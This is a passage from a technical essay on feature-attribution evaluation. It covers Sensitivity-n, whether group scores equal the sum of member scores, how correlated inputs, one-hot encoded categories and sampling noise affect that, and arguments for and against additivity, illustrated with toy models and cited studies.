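For each toy pair, this is a third of 6, or 2. Unlike the additivity gap, this error includes pairwise interactions between inputs inside the group and inputs outside it. In the model $6x_1x_2$, each input has a Shapley value of 3, but removing either one lowers the output by 6.

Merging the group into one feature does not help. The merged score counts $1/(b+1)$ of each interaction, which is never more than $a/(a+b)$, and in the toy model merging increases the shortfall from 2 to 3. Occlusion is the exception because its merged score is the removal effect by definition, so the two tests are the same.

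### Sensitivity-n

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, made this comparison into a general property. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set $S$ of $n$ inputs, the sum score equals the drop in output when zeros replace those inputs:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{S=0}).$$

With $n = 1$, this is the definition of occlusion. With $n$ equal to the number of inputs, it is efficiency.

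The product $6x_1x_2x_3$ shows why no scores can satisfy the property for every $n$. Removing any one, two or three inputs lowers the output by 6. For $n = 1$, each score must be 6. For $n = 2$, every pair must total 6, so each score must be 3. For $n = 3$, all three must total 6, so equal scores would be 2 each. Occlusion satisfies the property for $n = 1$, and the Shapley value satisfies it for $n = 3$.

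Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they compare satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly. They argue that $n = 1$ requires each score to equal the effect of removing that input alone, and $n = 2$ then requires the effect of removing any two inputs together to equal the sum of their separate effects. If inputs interact, this fails for some pair on some prediction, though on a given prediction the failure may appear only in larger sets. Suppose any one of three duplicate inputs is enough to produce an output of 1. Removing one or two of them doesn't change the output, so scores of zero satisfy $n = 1$ and $n = 2$, but removing all three lowers the output by 1.

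Since exact equality is out of reach, the test measures correlation instead:

$$\text{Sens}_n = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\left(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S=0})\right).$$

Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of inputs at each tested size, from one input to about 80% of them, and averaged the Pearson correlation over a thousand examples per dataset. Their models classified handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews.

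Occlusion did best for very small sets, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated Gradients did better for larger sets, as did DeepLIFT, which is faster and usually approximates Integrated Gradients well. In one digit image, for example, removing pixels in order of their occlusion scores changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. Many pixels in the empty centre of the image probably had little effect individually but a large effect together.

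On film reviews, a shallow network gave nearly perfect correlations for all methods at almost every $n$, because it treated each word almost independently. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of the change.

A high correlation does not mean that the sums are right. In the toy model, every method from the earlier sections gets a perfect result for pairs:

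| Method | Sum scores of the three pairs | Error of each sum | Correlation with removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, Integrated Gradients | 0.5, 0.5, 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | −0.5, −0.5, 3 | −3 | 1 |
| Occlusion, gradient times input | 8.5, 8.5, 12 | +6 | 1 |

A larger model would not necessarily expose the error. If a model with $N$ inputs adds up a separate contribution from each, then adds $k$ when all of them are present, every Shapley sum over $n$ inputs falls short of the effect of removing them by the same amount, $k(1 - n/N)$. As long as the separate contributions vary, the correlation is 1 for every $n$ below $N$, however large $k$ is. At $n = N$ there is only one set, so the correlation is undefined and cannot check efficiency. The average error would reveal the shortfall without extra runs of the model.

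### Image segments and the choice of baseline

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so 100 random sets of pixels cover very few of the possible combinations. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, therefore proposed Seg-Sensitivity-n, which divides the image into segments and removes random sets of them. They ran the pixel and segment versions 100 times each on 256 images per dataset. For large photographs, the segment version had a much higher signal-to-noise ratio, meaning its results varied less between runs relative to their average. The difference was smaller for small images.

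The segment version scores each segment by the average of its pixels' scores, so it is not strictly a test of sums. Suppose a model is additive and every pixel correctly scores 0.1. Removing a segment of 10 pixels lowers the model's output by 1, and removing one of 100 pixels lowers it by 10, but both segments score 0.1. The segment scores therefore don't predict the removal effects, even though the pixel scores are correct. Adding up the pixel scores within each segment would avoid this.

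*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines faithfulness correlation, which has the same formula as Sensitivity-n but allows any baseline. It requires only that the change in output be proportional to the sum of the scores, so a method whose scores are all twice as large as they should be can pass.

The ranking of methods can depend on the baseline. Bhatt and colleagues tested six methods on a model that predicts sepsis from hospital records, removing 20 features at a time. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients had the highest correlation (0.68) and the plain gradient had the lowest (0.28). With each feature's average as the baseline, the plain gradient had the highest correlation (0.63) and Integrated Gradients fell to 0.51.

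### How large the errors must be

Correlation doesn't measure how far the sums are from the removal effects. *Sum-of-Parts Models* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) adds up the absolute errors over all possible sets of inputs and examines how small any choice of scores can make the total. The paper attributes the errors to "correlated" features, meaning inputs that the model multiplies together, whether or not they are correlated in the data.

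Their main example is a product of $d$ inputs that are all 1. Removing one or more of them lowers the output from 1 to 0, so every non-empty set has a removal effect of 1. The scores in a set cannot add up to 1 for sets of every size. Finding the scores with the smallest total error is an optimisation problem called a linear program. Any valid solution of its companion problem, the dual, gives a lower bound on that error. You and colleagues computed these bounds for up to 20 inputs and found that they grow exponentially. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, states exponential growth in general as a conjecture.

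For the product, a short calculation settles the conjecture. The inputs are interchangeable and the total error is a convex function of the scores, so averaging the scores over all orderings of the inputs cannot increase it. It is therefore enough to consider equal scores $\alpha$, which give a total error of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} \binom{d}{k}\,|1 - k\alpha|.$$

For even $d$, this is smallest at $\alpha = 2/d$, where it equals $\binom{d}{d/2} - 1$, which grows almost as fast as $2^d$. With 20 inputs it is 184,755, within 1% of the curve that You and colleagues fitted to their computed bounds.

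The number of sets also grows exponentially, so the growth in total error is less alarming than it sounds. Twenty inputs form more than a million sets, and the average error per set is about 18% of the output. With 100 inputs, it is about 8%. However, these averages mostly reflect sets containing about half the inputs. With 20 inputs, the best scores are 0.1 each, although removing any single input reduces the output to zero. These scores also total 2, twice the actual output. Shapley values, which must total 1, have an average error of about one half.

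You et al. define a similar error for adding inputs to a fully masked example. For the product, scores of zero are then wrong only for the complete set. For a sum of two overlapping products, the smallest possible total error again seems to grow exponentially, but the average error per set stays tiny. In their example with 18 inputs, scores of zero have a total error of 128 over 262,144 sets. An explanation can therefore predict insertions well while giving no information.

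### Models with known answers

A removal test treats the model's response to masking as the correct answer. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) instead built networks for which they knew in advance what each input contributed. They set the weights by hand because designing the training data was not enough. One network they trained reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre of the image, which they had meant it to use. Their main network counts the pixels of certain colours and reports which colour is most common. Each pixel of that colour counts equally in favour of the answer, and pixels of the other colours count against it.

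DeepSHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values in neural networks, identified the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Neighbouring pixels of similar colour received both positive and negative scores, so summing the scores in a patch would cancel contributions that should accumulate. Integrated Gradients failed the test with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background, a very dark grey.

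Zhang and colleagues also used these networks to check the evaluation tests. They ranked attribution methods by the known answers and by three tests: Sensitivity-n, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels in order of their scores, and insertion adds them in that order. They then changed the network so that any colour outside the designed data would disturb its count, to imitate a trained network's unpredictable response to unfamiliar inputs.

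| Test | Rank correlation with the known answers | With unfamiliar colours disturbing the count |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |

Sensitivity-n came closest to the true ranking in both conditions. Its decline from 0.81 to 0.65 doesn't show how much it would decline on ordinary networks, because the strength of the disturbance was a design choice. The true ranking, which was based on known answers, also measured how well each method located the pixels that support the answer, not whether its sums were the right size.

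### The objection that masked inputs are unnatural

The most common objection to removal tests is that the removal itself can disturb the network. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs has probably never been given one with thousands of grey pixels scattered across it. Its output may change because the image is unlike its training data, even if the replaced pixels contained no useful information.

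The objection that masked inputs can look odd also applies to many attribution scores. Shapley values come from running the model on masked inputs, and Integrated Gradients uses blends of the input and the baseline, which can look just as odd. If the scores and the test use the same masking rule, comparing them is still fair because both describe the same value function, though that function may reveal little about the model's behaviour on normal inputs. If the masking rules differ, a mismatch may come from the masking alone.

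One response is to use masks that alter the image less. Gevaert and colleagues compared replacing pixels with the dataset's average, with random values and with a blur of their neighbours. Blurring keeps the image closer to a natural one but may leave some of the information in place. In eight tests related to deletion and insertion, results using the average and results using the blur correlated at 0.78 to 0.92. Results using random values agreed less well with those using the average, with a correlation as low as 0.54 in one test. High agreement suggests that the results don't depend much on the choice of mask, though all the masks could distort them in the same way.

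Another option is to remove fewer features. Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15% of the pixels in their deletion test. For Sensitivity-n, a similar limit would mean using only small sets, where sums are often least accurate.

A third response, called Remove and Retrain, retrains the model on masked images so that they become familiar. Gevaert and colleagues object that the retrained model can rely on different pixels, and that the shape of the masked area may itself reveal the answer. The first objection rules out retraining for a test of sums, because the scores explain the original model and the removal effects would come from another one.

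### Recent tests on language models

For text, some researchers use soft masking, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this favours methods with high average scores, because those methods keep more words. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and DeepLIFT kept 20. Random scores also beat DeepLIFT, 0.132 to 0.087, in a test of whether the kept words preserve the model's prediction.

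Huang and Chan correct for this by rescaling each method's scores so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. Most methods then beat random scores, but only when the model keeps more than about half of the text. They acknowledge that the masked text may still differ from natural text. In their version, each random draw still replaces whole word vectors with zeros, so the masking is soft only on average. Because the scores must also lie between 0 and 1, the test cannot check signs or sums.

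Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method for SAE Features*, studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, and scored 116 of them for their part in judging a film review as positive or negative. They then strengthened each of the 116 features and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

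SHAP and the two gradient methods agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but they agreed less well with the measured effects. For SHAP, the correlation was 0.28 for the size of the effects and $-0.16$ for their direction, and the latter was not statistically significant. Adding up scores like these is risky if their signs are unreliable.

The attribution scores explained a small classifier trained on the features, while the interventions changed the output of GPT-2. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from differences between the two models. The experiment also mostly tested single features, so it gives only indirect evidence about sums.

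### When a method passes only one of the tests

Integrated Gradients gives the pair $\{x_1, x_2\}$ a score of 0.5 whether or not the two inputs are merged, but removing them lowers the model's output by 2.5. A user can regroup the inputs without changing the total but cannot use that total to predict the effect of removing them. With a fixed baseline, measuring that effect takes only one more run of the model, with the group masked.

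The Shapley value behaves the same way in models with only pairwise interactions, such as Kępczyński and Skibski's example of two goods that each need two producers.

The reverse is also possible. Consider

$$v = 6x_1x_2x_3 - 4x_1x_3,$$

whose Shapley values are 0, 2 and 0:

| Pair | Sum score | Merged score | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $\{x_2, x_3\}$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
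| $\{x_1, x_3\}$ | 0 | −1 | 2 |

For the first two pairs, the sum predicts the removal effect exactly, although merging halves the score, because two errors cancel. The three-way interaction makes the sum 2 too low, and the negative pairwise interaction makes it 2 too high. For the third pair, the pairwise interaction lies wholly inside the group and causes no error, so the sum is 2 too low.

If all the interaction effects that involve a group have the same sign, they cannot cancel. The Shapley sum then equals the removal effect only if no interaction crosses the group's boundary, in which case the merged score is the same too. If a Shapley sum matches the removal effect but differs from the merged score, that is a sign that positive and negative interactions are cancelling, and that sums of the same scores may not match the removal effect for other groups.

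## Correlated inputs, encoded categories and sampling noise

The model $f(x) = x_3$ returns its third input and ignores the other two. It has no interactions, and with a fixed baseline every group's sum score equals its merged score. If the inputs are correlated and the masking accounts for that correlation, the two scores can differ and even have opposite signs.

### How correlation creates interactions

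Marginal and conditional masking define two value functions for the same model. With capital letters for random draws from the data, they are

$$v_M(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)], \qquad v_C(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

Only the conditional version fits the masked inputs to the ones that stay.

Suppose the three inputs are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and we want to explain the prediction at $(1.8, 1.8, 0.4)$. Under marginal masking, only $x_3$ matters, so the Shapley values are $(0, 0, 0.4)$ and no group has a gap.

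Under conditional masking, the other two inputs also carry information because they help predict $x_3$. Knowing that $x_1 = 1.8$ raises the expected output from 0 to $0.5 \times 1.8 = 0.9$, and knowing $x_2$ alone does the same. Knowing both raises it only to 1.2 because their information about $x_3$ largely overlaps. Once $x_3$ is known, the output is 0.4 regardless of the other inputs. The value function therefore has a three-way interaction effect of 0.6, although the model has no interactions.

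The Shapley values are now $(0.35, 0.35, -0.3)$. The only input that the model uses gets a negative score because the value expected from the other two is above 0.4. For the pair $\{x_1, x_3\}$, the sum score is 0.05 and the merged score is $-0.05$. The gap of 0.1 is one sixth of the three-way effect, which matches the gap formula.

With a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair, the three-way effect in this model is

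$$I(\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}) = \frac{\rho^2}{1+\rho}\,(x_1 + x_2).$$

Because the correlation is squared, weak correlation has little effect. For the same inputs, the gap is 0.005 at a correlation of 0.1 and 0.26 at 0.9. If only two of the three inputs correlate, a linear model has no gap, because the dependence creates only a two-way effect.

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, give both scores for any linear model $f = c_1x_1 + \dots + c_nx_n$. The marginal Shapley value of an input is $c_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, which doesn't involve the other inputs, so group scores always add up. The conditional value has two parts:

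$$\phi_i = c_i\Big(x_i - \sum_{S \not\ni i} w_S\,\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid x_S]\Big) + \sum_{j \neq i} c_j \sum_{S \not\ni i,j} w_S\Big(\mathbb{E}[X_j \mid x_{S \cup \{i\}}] - \mathbb{E}[X_j \mid x_S]\Big),$$

where $w_S$ is the usual Shapley weight. The part in front measures how far the input lies from what the others predicted. The remaining sum credits it with what it reveals about the others, so an input with a coefficient of zero can still get a score.

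Filom and colleagues describe marginal scores as true to the model and conditional scores as true to the data. Testing group additivity with both helps locate the source of a gap. A gap that appears only under conditional masking probably comes from dependence between the inputs. A gap under marginal masking comes from interactions in the model, although some of these may involve combinations of inputs that never occur in practice.

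When an input is masked, the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, the fast SHAP algorithm for tree models, averages over the branches that split on that input, weighting each by how often the training data took it. Filom and colleagues show that this method estimates neither of the two value functions and can rank features differently for two trees that compute the same function.

*Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2022) compared TreeSHAP with exact conditional scores for a tree-based model whose five inputs had a correlation of 0.7. TreeSHAP's relative error, summed over the five inputs, averaged 3.31, against 0.90 for the paper's own estimator. With uncorrelated inputs, TreeSHAP did well. According to Laberge and Pequignot, the SHAP library switches to a version that ignores correlation whenever the user supplies a reference dataset. The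 same few lines of code can therefore test different value functions, depending on whether the user supplies that optional argument.

### When groups are certain to add up

The groupShapley paper by Jullum and colleagues gives two conditions that together guarantee agreement under conditional masking. All the features must first be split into groups $G_1, \dots, G_k$.

- The model is a sum of functions that each use one group only, $f(x) = \sum_i f_{G_i}(x_{G_i})$.
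- The groups are statistically independent of each other. Inputs within a group may depend on each other in any way.

The proof works by splitting the value function. The additive form lets one take the expectation of each $f_{G_i}$ separately. Independence means that inputs from other groups say nothing about that expectation. So

$$v(S) = \sum_i v_{G_i}(S \cap G_i),$$

and no interaction effect crosses from one group to another. Each group then forms a closed game of its own. By efficiency, its members' scores sum to $v_{G_i}(G_i)$, and treating the group as one player gives the same amount. That amount is also easy to compute, since it needs only the value of the whole group.

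Jullum and colleagues stress that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Their method merges all the groups at once, so the shares differ slightly from those for a single merged group. If an interaction involves $t$ inputs from $g$ groups, and $a$ of those inputs are in the group of interest, the group's share is $a/t$ before merging and $1/g$ after. The shares are equal whenever the interaction has the same number of inputs from each group it involves. For example, a product of two inputs from different groups violates the additivity condition, but each group's share is one half both before and after merging.

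### The groupShapley simulation

Jullum and colleagues tested what happens when the conditions fail. They drew ten normally distributed inputs with variance 1 and gave every pair the same correlation, set to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. Grouping A had two groups of four inputs and one of two, and grouping B had five pairs. For each of 100 test cases, they computed the absolute difference between each group's groupShapley score and the sum of its single scores, then averaged over the groups. They rescaled every model to a standard deviation of 1 to make the differences comparable.

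Three of the models were linear in the inputs, and three used the cosine of each input. Within each family, one model had no joint terms, one had them only within groups, and one had them only between groups. The joint terms were plain products in the linear family and $ab + ab^2 + a^2b$ in the cosine family.

| Model | Difference at zero correlation | As correlation rises |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no joint terms | sampling error only | grows |
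| Linear, products within groups | sampling error only | grows |
| Linear, products between groups | no visible increase | grows |
| Cosine, no joint terms | sampling error only | grows |
| Cosine, joint terms within groups | sampling error only | grows |
| Cosine, joint terms between groups | large | stays about the same |

The linear results match the predictions from the shares. Products between groups involve only two inputs each, so they cause no difference on their own. Correlation among all ten inputs creates effects that involve three or more inputs and are spread unevenly over the groups.

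The difference in the last row is puzzling because its joint terms also involve only two inputs each, so with independent inputs the exact scores must agree. Jullum and colleagues attribute the difference to the non-linear interactions, but that can't be the cause if they used the model they wrote down. The cause could be estimation error, since terms such as $ab^2$ occasionally take very large values, or a fault in the code. The result doesn't show that non-linear pairwise interactions cause a gap.

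Jullum and colleagues also fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups. Strong dependence within the groups did no harm as long as dependence between them was weak. The difference rose with any increase in between-group correlation under grouping A, but only at high correlation under grouping B.

Differences were generally larger under grouping A. Jullum and colleagues suggest that summing more features per group adds variance. Interactions split unevenly between groups may also contribute. If an interaction involves four features from one group of A and one from another, the first group's share of it is 4/5 before the features are merged into groups and 1/2 after. Between two pairs, the most uneven split is two features and one, so the larger share changes from 2/3 to 1/2. Grouping A also has fewer groups, so each score covers more of the prediction.

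### Categories encoded as columns

In one-hot encoding, a categorical feature has one column for each possible value, and exactly one column holds a 1. Dummy encoding leaves out one of these columns because the others determine it. In both encodings, the columns depend on each other. The feature's score is usually calculated by adding up the scores of its columns.

Suppose a model predicts how much more electricity than average a home will use on a given day. Homes with electric heating use 12 extra units for each degree below the normal temperature, and homes with gas or oil heating use none. The three heating types are equally common, the temperature doesn't depend on the heating type, and it is normal on average. The home to explain has electric heating, and the day is one degree colder than normal, so the prediction is 12.

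When heating is a single input, the calculation has two players. The cold day alone has a value of 4, the average over the three types of home. Electric heating alone has a value of 0, because the average day is not cold. The Shapley values are therefore $(4 + 12)/2 = 8$ for the weather and $(0 + 8)/2 = 4$ for the heating.

With separate columns, the method can also learn part of the category. If it knows only that the day is cold and the home doesn't have gas heating, the home could have electric or oil heating, and the expected extra use is 6. These in-between values alter the result:

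| How heating enters the model | Heating, columns summed | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| One category | 4 | 8 |
| Three columns | 3 | 9 |
| Two columns, oil left out | 3.67 | 8.33 |
| Two columns, electric left out | 4.67 | 7.33 |

All four rows describe the same model, home and data, and use conditional masking. The sum for heating depends on which column the programmer dropped. The weather's score also changes, even though that input is unchanged. As Amoukou and colleagues point out, summing the columns distorts the explanation of every variable in the model.

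Under marginal masking, the columns cause a different problem, because the method mixes columns from different homes. It may feed the model a home with both electric and gas heating, or with no heating at all. What the model returns for such a home is an accident of training. In one version of the model, the extra use could be $12x \cdot z_{\text{electric}}$, where $x$ is the number of degrees below normal and each $z$ is a column. Another version might also check the other columns:

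$$12x \cdot z_{\text{electric}}\,(1 - z_{\text{gas}})(1 - z_{\text{oil}}).$$

The two versions give the same output for every home that can exist, but the heating columns' scores sum to 4 in the simpler version and 5.33 in the other.

### Correcting the category's score

Scoring the columns as one player removes both problems. The columns are then always present or masked together. Each possible answer corresponds to exactly one valid pattern of 0s and 1s, so every expectation is the same as in the unencoded model. Amoukou and colleagues prove this for conditional masking, and Filom and colleagues for marginal masking, where the stand-in columns now come from a single real home. In the example, merging gives 4 for heating and 8 for weather under every encoding. A model with several encoded categories needs all of them merged at once, because any category left split can still distort the other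 scores.

The Owen value, which splits each group's share among its members, is useful when the columns matter separately. With the three heating columns as one group, it gives 2.33 to the electric column and 0.83 to each of the others, which add up to 4. Filom and colleagues describe adding the columns' ordinary Shapley values as a common misconception, and prove that adding their Owen values recovers the category's score. They extend the proof to other rules, including the Banzhaf value. In these versions, the chosen rule sets each group's share, and Shapley weights then divide that share among the group's columns.

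For tree models, the merged calculation needs little extra work. TreeSHAP follows each path through a tree and records which features must take their actual value and which the baseline value. Laberge and Pequignot replace each column in these records with the category it belongs to, and prove that the result is the exact merged score under baseline masking. The SHAP library did not support this when they published it in 2022, so they released their own code.

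Published comparisons suggest that summing can produce large errors. Amoukou and colleagues built a model with three numerical inputs and a category with three equally likely values, where the category determined the coefficients of the other inputs. In the example they show, the sign of the category's summed score changed with the encoding and was often the opposite of the true sign. The relative error was large for almost all of 1,000 new cases, and dummy encoding did much worse than one-hot encoding. Ordinary models may show smaller errors, because relative error exaggerates mistakes in scores close to zero and the coefficients in this model differed strongly between categories.

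In Amoukou and colleagues' census data, education looked important when they summed the scores of its columns and unimportant when they merged the columns. In the original 2021 version of this comparison, they calculated the scores with path-dependent TreeSHAP, which they found to be inaccurate for dependent inputs. The comparison shows that the choice between summing and merging matters in common software, but the gap between exact scores might be larger or smaller.

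### Noise from sampling

All the gaps so far come from exact scores. In a larger model, software has to estimate the scores, and the estimates vary from run to run. KernelSHAP samples random sets of inputs and fits a weighted regression to the model's outputs. LIME also fits a regression, using the model's outputs on randomly masked copies of the input. Other programs add inputs in random orders and average the change each one causes. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

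For the model $-3.5x_1 + 6x_1x_2x_3$ from the earlier sections, the sum score of $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is 0.5 and the merged score is $-0.5$. In a single random order, however, the pair's total change is always either $-3.5$ or 2.5. The variance per order is 8 for the sum score and 9 for the merged score, so with $m$ orders in each of two independent runs, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8 + 9}{m}}.$$

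With 20 orders, the standard error is 0.92, nearly as large as the true gap of 1. The estimated scores would then have the same sign about 35% of the time, although the true signs differ. With 100 orders, the standard error is 0.41.

The error of a sum score depends on how its members' errors are correlated as well as on their size. The variance of the sum for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 16 if the method estimates each input from separate orders, but 8 if it uses the same orders for all inputs, because the two errors then partly cancel.

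Merging also changes the sampling error because it changes the number of players. Twelve inputs form 4,096 sets, but merging four of them leaves nine players and 512 sets. A program that evaluates up to 2,000 sets could compute the merged score exactly but only estimate the sum score. Even after grouping, there can be too many sets to evaluate them all. In *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley* (2021), Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas explain a model of bowel disease with 4,834 genes in 23 groups, which form more than eight million sets. The researchers sampled 5,000 of these and accepted some approximation error.

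LIME gives more weight to masked copies that stay close to the original, and merging can change how it measures closeness. A gap in LIME scores may therefore remain even with unlimited samples.

### Telling a real gap from noise

With few inputs and a fixed baseline, exact computation shows whether a group's sum score and merged score match. Fifteen inputs require 32,768 runs of the model, and 20 require about a million. These runs produce a table of values from which every sum score and merged score can be calculated, so testing more groups takes no further runs. Jullum and colleagues know of no general result for computing group scores from single scores or the reverse, so the calculation relies on the full table.

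Marginal and conditional masking add a second source of noise because each value is an average over stand-ins. Filom and colleagues note that the mean squared error from a background dataset typically shrinks in inverse proportion to its size. Using the same background rows in both runs prevents a chance difference between samples from looking like a gap. In the groupShapley simulation, Jullum and colleagues averaged 1,000 random draws for each value. For a model whose output has a standard deviation of 1, such an average has an error of up to about 0.03. This sampling error is why their differences were not exactly zero even when both conditions of the theorem held.

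When exact computation isn't feasible, one can repeat both runs with new random seeds and record the gap $d_r$ each time. With $R$ repetitions, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true gap is

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt R},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the recorded gaps and $t$ is about 2.26 for ten repetitions. An interval that excludes zero is evidence of a real gap. For ten repetitions of 100 orders each, the toy pair's interval would typically run from about 0.7 to 1.3. A test of many groups needs a stricter threshold, since among 1,000 groups with no gap, about 50 intervals would exclude zero by chance. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the scores are equal. For that, the whole interval has to lie within a tolerance chosen in advance.

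Using the same random masks in both runs makes the comparison more precise, because much of their error cancels. Using the same seed is not enough, because a program with fewer players will turn the same random numbers into different masks. If the method samples random orders, one can draw an order of the separate inputs, then derive the merged order by putting the group in the place of one chosen member, say $x_1$, and dropping the other members. Every order of the remaining units is still equally likely.

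For the toy pair, this gives a gap of 6 in the order $x_1, x_3, x_2$ and 0 in the other five, which averages to the correct value of 1. Letting each member of the pair take the role of $x_1$ and averaging the results reduces the noise further:

| Method, with 100 orders | Standard error of the gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.41 | ±0.81 |
| Same orders, group takes the place of $x_1$ | 0.22 | ±0.44 |
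| Same orders, averaged over both members | 0.14 | ±0.28 |

Independent runs would need 340 orders to match the precision in the second row and 850 to match the third.

The repeated runs have to use the model under test, because an additive control model wouldn't show any of this noise. With a fixed baseline, each input to an additive model changes the output by the same amount in every order, so even a single order gives the exact scores.

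Retraining is a separate source of variation because it changes the model itself. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, surveyed 77 public datasets and found that in 68% of them, retraining with a different random seed could change which of two correlated features ranked as more important. In gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another, the feature the model happens to use first gets most of the credit, and its near-duplicate gets little. Averaging the importance scores over at least 25 retrained models reduced the rate of these reversals to below 1%.

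If the two runs of a test use separately trained copies of a model, a shift in credit between correlated features could be mistaken for an effect of merging. Repeating the whole test on each of several retrained models shows whether the gap is specific to one of them.

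## Should a group's score equal the sum of its parts?

Researchers disagree about whether a gap between a group's sum score and its merged score is a fault. Many users assume that scores add up, some researchers who work on text require that phrase scores not add up, and Zheng and colleagues treat the gap as information about the model.

### Reasons to want equal scores

One reason to want group additivity is that a model's units are often arbitrary. A language model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may keep one word whole and split another, and readers don't care where it cuts. Suppose a model adds 6 to its output only when two particular words are both present. If each word is one token, the Shapley value gives each 3. If the tokenizer splits the first word in two and the model adds 6 only when all three tokens are present, each token gets 2. The first word then has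 a sum score of 4 and the second has 2, although the model responds to the two words as before. Under a method with group additivity, the first word would get the same score whether or not it was split.

Another solution, besides additivity, is to compute Shapley values for whole words, which also gives 3 and 3 however the tokenizer splits them. This works when people agree on the right unit, as they mostly do for words and for categories such as marital status. They don't agree on how to divide a photograph into patches or a sentence into phrases, so additivity would help most there. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets users group the words of a text as they like and measures how faithful the resulting explanation is. Units aren't arbitrary when users choose them for a purpose, and those users may want a score that changes with the units.

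Another reason is that people do add scores. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums the SHAP values of a word's tokens to get the word's score, on the grounds that summing "preserves the additive property of SHAP values". Summing does preserve the total over the whole text, but it doesn't guarantee that each word gets the score it would get as a single unit. *DocXEval* (2026), which compares explanations of models that read documents, instead scales down the scores of larger groups so that a word or image patch doesn't look important merely because it contains many features. If group scores were additive, plain sums would match them, but rescaled sums could still differ. Because people add scores, a gap between the sum and the group's own score can mislead them, but this doesn't settle which of the two they should use.

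The sign of a group's score matters most to the explanation. If the pair $\{x_1, x_2\}$ in the toy model $-3.5x_1 + 6x_1x_2x_3$ described a loan applicant's job, the sum score of 0.5 would suggest that the job helped the application. The merged score of $-0.5$ would suggest that it hurt the application, so a lender could not give the applicant both explanations without contradiction.

But a score's sign can also change for a good reason when the scored unit gets larger. In *Joint Shapley Values*, Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021) scored the words of a film review that said fans of detective stories "won't be disappointed". The word "disappointed" had a negative score, and the set {won't, disappointed} had a positive one. This change is correct because the two words together mean something different from "disappointed" alone. In the loan example, by contrast, the two conflicting scores belong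 to the same inputs.

The joint Shapley value is not designed for additivity either. It adds inputs in groups of up to $k$ members and scores each group by the average change it causes when added. These groups overlap, and their scores together sum to the output. In a majority vote among three people with $k = 2$, each person gets $1/9$ and each pair gets $2/9$, for a total of 1. The Shapley value gives each person $1/3$, but a pair merged into a single player gets 1, because two votes always win.

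### Why a phrase may need its own score

The most direct opposition to additivity comes from Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, who study how language models combine words. They require that the score of a phrase $p$ differ from the sum of its words' scores:

$$\phi(p) \neq \sum_{i \in p} \phi_i.$$

Their example is "not interesting", a negative phrase that contains the positive word "interesting". They argue that no way of splitting the phrase's score between the two words can show that "not" reverses the meaning of "interesting".

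Suppose a sentiment model scores a two-word review $-1$ if only "not" is present, $2$ if only "interesting" is present, and $-3$ if both are. The interaction effect is then $-3 - (-1) - 2 = -4$.

| Rule | "not" | "interesting" | Sum score | Score of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word alone | −1 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Shapley value | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Occlusion | −5 | −2 | −7 | −3 |

Occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score because removing it makes the review less negative. The Shapley value gives it 0. Only the scores for each word on its own show that "not" turned a positive word into a negative phrase.

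The Shapley values of the words here add up to the phrase's score, because the interaction lies wholly inside the phrase. Negation is therefore not a counterexample to group additivity itself. Jin and colleagues want the phrase's score to differ from the sum of its words' scores, which happens when each word's score excludes the other word's influence. Their other requirement, context independence, is that scores exclude such influence. They want a phrase to have the same score in every sentence, so that the difference between its score and those of its parts shows what combining them added.

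Jin and colleagues propose Sampling and Occlusion to approximate such scores. It replaces ten words around the phrase with words drawn from a language model, masks the phrase and records the change in the output. It then averages this change over 20 such replacements. Few of the sampled neighbours of "interesting" will be "not", so "interesting" can keep a positive score.

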